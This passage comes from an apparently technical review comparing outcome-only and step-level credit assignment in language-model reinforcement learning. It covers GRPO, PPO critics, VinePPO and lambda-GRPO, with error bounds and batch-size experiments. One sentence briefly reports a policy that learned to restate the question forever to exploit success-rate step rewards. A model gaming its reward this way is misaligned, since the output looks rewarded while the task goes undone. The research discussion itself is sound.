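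Their method fits a step-reward function $\hat r$ to the outcome data by least squares, so that the fitted rewards in each solution add up to roughly the recorded total. Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use the fitted ones. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a new policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

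$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the new policy's probability of reaching the pair to the old policy's probability of reaching it.

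Surprisingly, $C$ compares single steps rather than whole solutions. Suppose a task has ten choices, and the old policy gets each one right 25% of the time while the new policy always does. A perfect run is then $4^{10}$ times as likely under the new policy, which is more than a million. But if the situation at each choice doesn't depend on the earlier choices, the ratio for any single step is only 4. The proof relies on different histories passing through the same state and then continuing in different ways. In one solution, an error in the fitted rewards before that state might cancel an error after it. But the two wouldn't cancel in every combination of history and continuation, so they would show up as mismatches with the recorded totals.

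Text has no such shared states, because a prefix contains its whole history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models at the token level, coverage of steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, so $C$ is again above a million in the example. The equivalence still holds, because the worst-case bounds for step-labelled data contain the same coefficient. But both guarantees are then too weak to explain why training works with the amounts of data developers use.

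The dependence on $H$, the number of steps, also matters, because a factor of $H^{3/2}$ in the error becomes a factor of $H^3$ in the number of solutions needed. That factor is 1,000 for ten steps and 27 million for 300. This is an upper limit, and the true penalty may be far smaller. Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to future research. Still, learning from one reward per answer could be "no more difficult up to polynomial factors" and require more additional solutions than any laboratory could afford.

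Even a perfect equivalence would leave room for better algorithms, because the theorem is about the expected total reward, and many step-reward functions give the same totals. In the running example, one function could put the whole outcome on the last step, and another could give each step its true advantage, plus 0.35 at the start. Every response has the same total under both, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. But in training, crediting each step with its own advantage gives the noise scale of 1.3, compared with 8.2 when each step is credited with the whole outcome.

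VinePPO and PRIME also learn only from outcome labels, so the theory supports them over human step labels as much as it supports GRPO. Jia and colleagues attribute any practical gap between outcome and process supervision to limitations of the algorithms, and VinePPO is an attempt to remove one of these.

The same paper also shows that when the step rewards are the advantages of any policy $\mu$, maximizing their sum leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome. For text, this follows because the advantages add up to the outcome minus a starting value that depends only on the problem. Jia and colleagues also prove that using success rates themselves as step rewards can lead to a worse policy. The policy that Setlur and colleagues saw restating the question forever is a practical example.

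### Step credit hidden inside GRPO

A more direct defence of GRPO is that it already distinguishes steps. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this happens whenever some responses in a group share an opening. The shared tokens follow identical prefixes, so the model gives them the same probabilities in each response, and the update depends only on the sum of the credits they receive. Replacing each credit with the average leaves that sum, and therefore the update, unchanged. The average estimates the success rate after the shared opening, relative to the group's mean and divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore makes the same update as an algorithm that scores openings by sampling. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group.

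A group of four rollouts from the running example might include two that open with A and two that open with B, all worded differently after the opening step. One of the A rollouts succeeds, and the other three rollouts fail.

| Rollout | GRPO credit for every token | Equivalent credit for first step | For everything after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | +1.73 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| A, wrong answer | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
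| B, wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Across the group, GRPO reinforces A even though one of its rollouts failed, because A's net credit is 1.73 − 0.58, which equals 2 × 0.58 up to rounding. So the claim is correct, and saying that GRPO ignores steps is slightly unfair. But the third column describes the same update as the second, so it adds no information and removes no noise. The noise scale of 8.2 already includes this averaging across rollouts. If the group had contained one rollout of each of the four kinds, both openings would have had a success rate of one half and neither would have received any net credit.

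The hidden scores also differ from a step's advantage because they compare the success rate after the step with the success rate of the bare problem, rather than with the rate just before the step. If both A rollouts had used the same filler sentence, the filler would have received +0.58 as well. TEMPO, by contrast, changes the update by adding the difference in value at each fork.

The amount of text the hidden credit covers depends on how many opening tokens the responses share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found branching openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses, and in every group of 36. This condition is easy to meet, because two responses only need to share one more token after diverging from a third. The shared portion grew as training went on and accuracy levelled off, probably because the policy's responses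 became less varied.

Sullivan and Koller consider GRPO flawed because it counts a shared opening once for every response that contains it. To show this, they had a small model choose left or right four times. One path earned +1, the seven other paths with the same first turn earned −1, and the remaining eight paths earned +0.7. By the end of each of five GRPO runs, the model never took the best path. Their correction, $\lambda$-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. With this change, the model took the best path 75% of the time. VinePPO would probably struggle here too, because the first turn on the best path lowers the expected reward until the policy can complete that path.

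In two pairs of runs on the distilled model, $\lambda$-GRPO averaged 55.8% on five mathematics benchmarks against 48.4% for ordinary GRPO, and 57.4% against 53.9%. The first gain partly reflects a poor GRPO run, which left the model below the 51.8% it scored before training. On a small Llama model, $\lambda$-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than GRPO in one pair and 0.2 points lower in the other. Sullivan and Koller suggest that GRPO's hidden signal may make explicit step rewards unnecessary. Their results, if they hold up, point the other way, because a different weighting of steps could help only if GRPO's weighting left room for improvement.

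### More rollouts or better credit?

The practical argument for outcome-only credit is that its main fault is noise, which more rollouts reduce. Errors in a critic or a learned scorer don't average away. Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO with GRPO at the same batch sizes and with the same policy objective.

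Their analysis describes each method by its noise scale $\nu$ and its *alignment* $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't raise the result above $c$. Suppose an imperfect critic in the running example gives $c=0.95$ and $\nu=1.3$, while outcome-only credit has $c=1$ and $\nu=8.2$. The critic's gradient is then more accurate for batches of up to about 63 rollouts, and outcome-only credit is more accurate for larger ones. With a hundred filler steps, outcome-only credit has a noise scale of about 450, and the crossover moves to about 4,200 rollouts.

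The experiments followed the same pattern. The table gives the smallest batch size at and above which GRPO matched or outperformed PPO. The columns differ in how much PPO relied on its critic. For long responses, the weight of the final reward at the first token is about 0.00005 under heavy reliance, 0.14 under medium and 0.51 under light.

| Task | Heavy reliance | Medium reliance | Light reliance |
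|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| Simulated runner, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics, up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks, up to 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

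When Wei and colleagues accounted for training compute, critics helped at small budgets but brought diminishing returns at larger ones. Once GRPO had caught up, it reached a similar score with less compute because it had no second network to train. This is the best available comparison at matched compute, and for mathematics it largely supports the defenders of GRPO. However, it covers only language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Its critics also received information hidden from the policy (in mathematics, the reference answer and a worked solution), so an ordinary critic might do worse.

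VinePPO's gradient, by contrast, is unbiased before clipping and repeated updates, so larger batches don't expose a fixed error. Its disadvantage against outcome-only credit is the amount of text it generates. With a hundred filler steps in the running example, nine continuations per prefix would cut the noise scale from about 450 to 72. But each rollout would then require about 464 responses' worth of text, so matching the noise to the signal would take more than 33,000 responses' worth, compared with 450 for outcome-only credit. Longer chains make outcome-only credit noisier, but they also give VinePPO more prefixes to value. The gap would narrow if VinePPO branched at fewer points or if outcomes were settled early.

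VinePPO's time savings over PPO and PRIME's gain over RLOO are evidence that finer credit assignment helps in real training. But neither experiment tested which batch size lets an outcome-only method make the best use of the same compute.

### Why long agent tasks may be different

Sampling more rollouts is practical when each one is a page of algebra, but harder when rollouts are long. In Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch size they tried. A batch of 2,048 attempts, each at the full limit of 65,536 tokens, would contain 134 million tokens for a single update. They trained each version only once on these tasks, so the exact batch size at which GRPO caught up is uncertain.

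R1's success is also weaker evidence that one reward per answer works for software engineering. DeepSeek applied little large-scale reinforcement learning there, because checking each attempt took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. The gap was much larger on the AIME 2024 math competition, where R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

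KAT-Coder's developers give reasons for using a critic that don't arise in mathematics. Their software may compress an agent's history or hand part of the job to a second agent, so one session becomes several training samples with different beginnings and the same outcome. GRPO then has no obvious group in which to compare them. A critic can also use test results that are hidden from the policy, and extra rewards at particular turns let the developers penalize a bad tool call without penalizing the whole session. The developers don't support these reasons with a direct comparison between PPO and GRPO.

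The critic doesn't have to be large. *Odysseus* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to play games lasting more than 100 turns, notes that a critic built from a large model nearly doubles memory and compute. It instead uses a small image-processing network that predicts one value per turn. But the games supply frequent rewards, so a network that small might learn much less from a single reward at the end of a software task.
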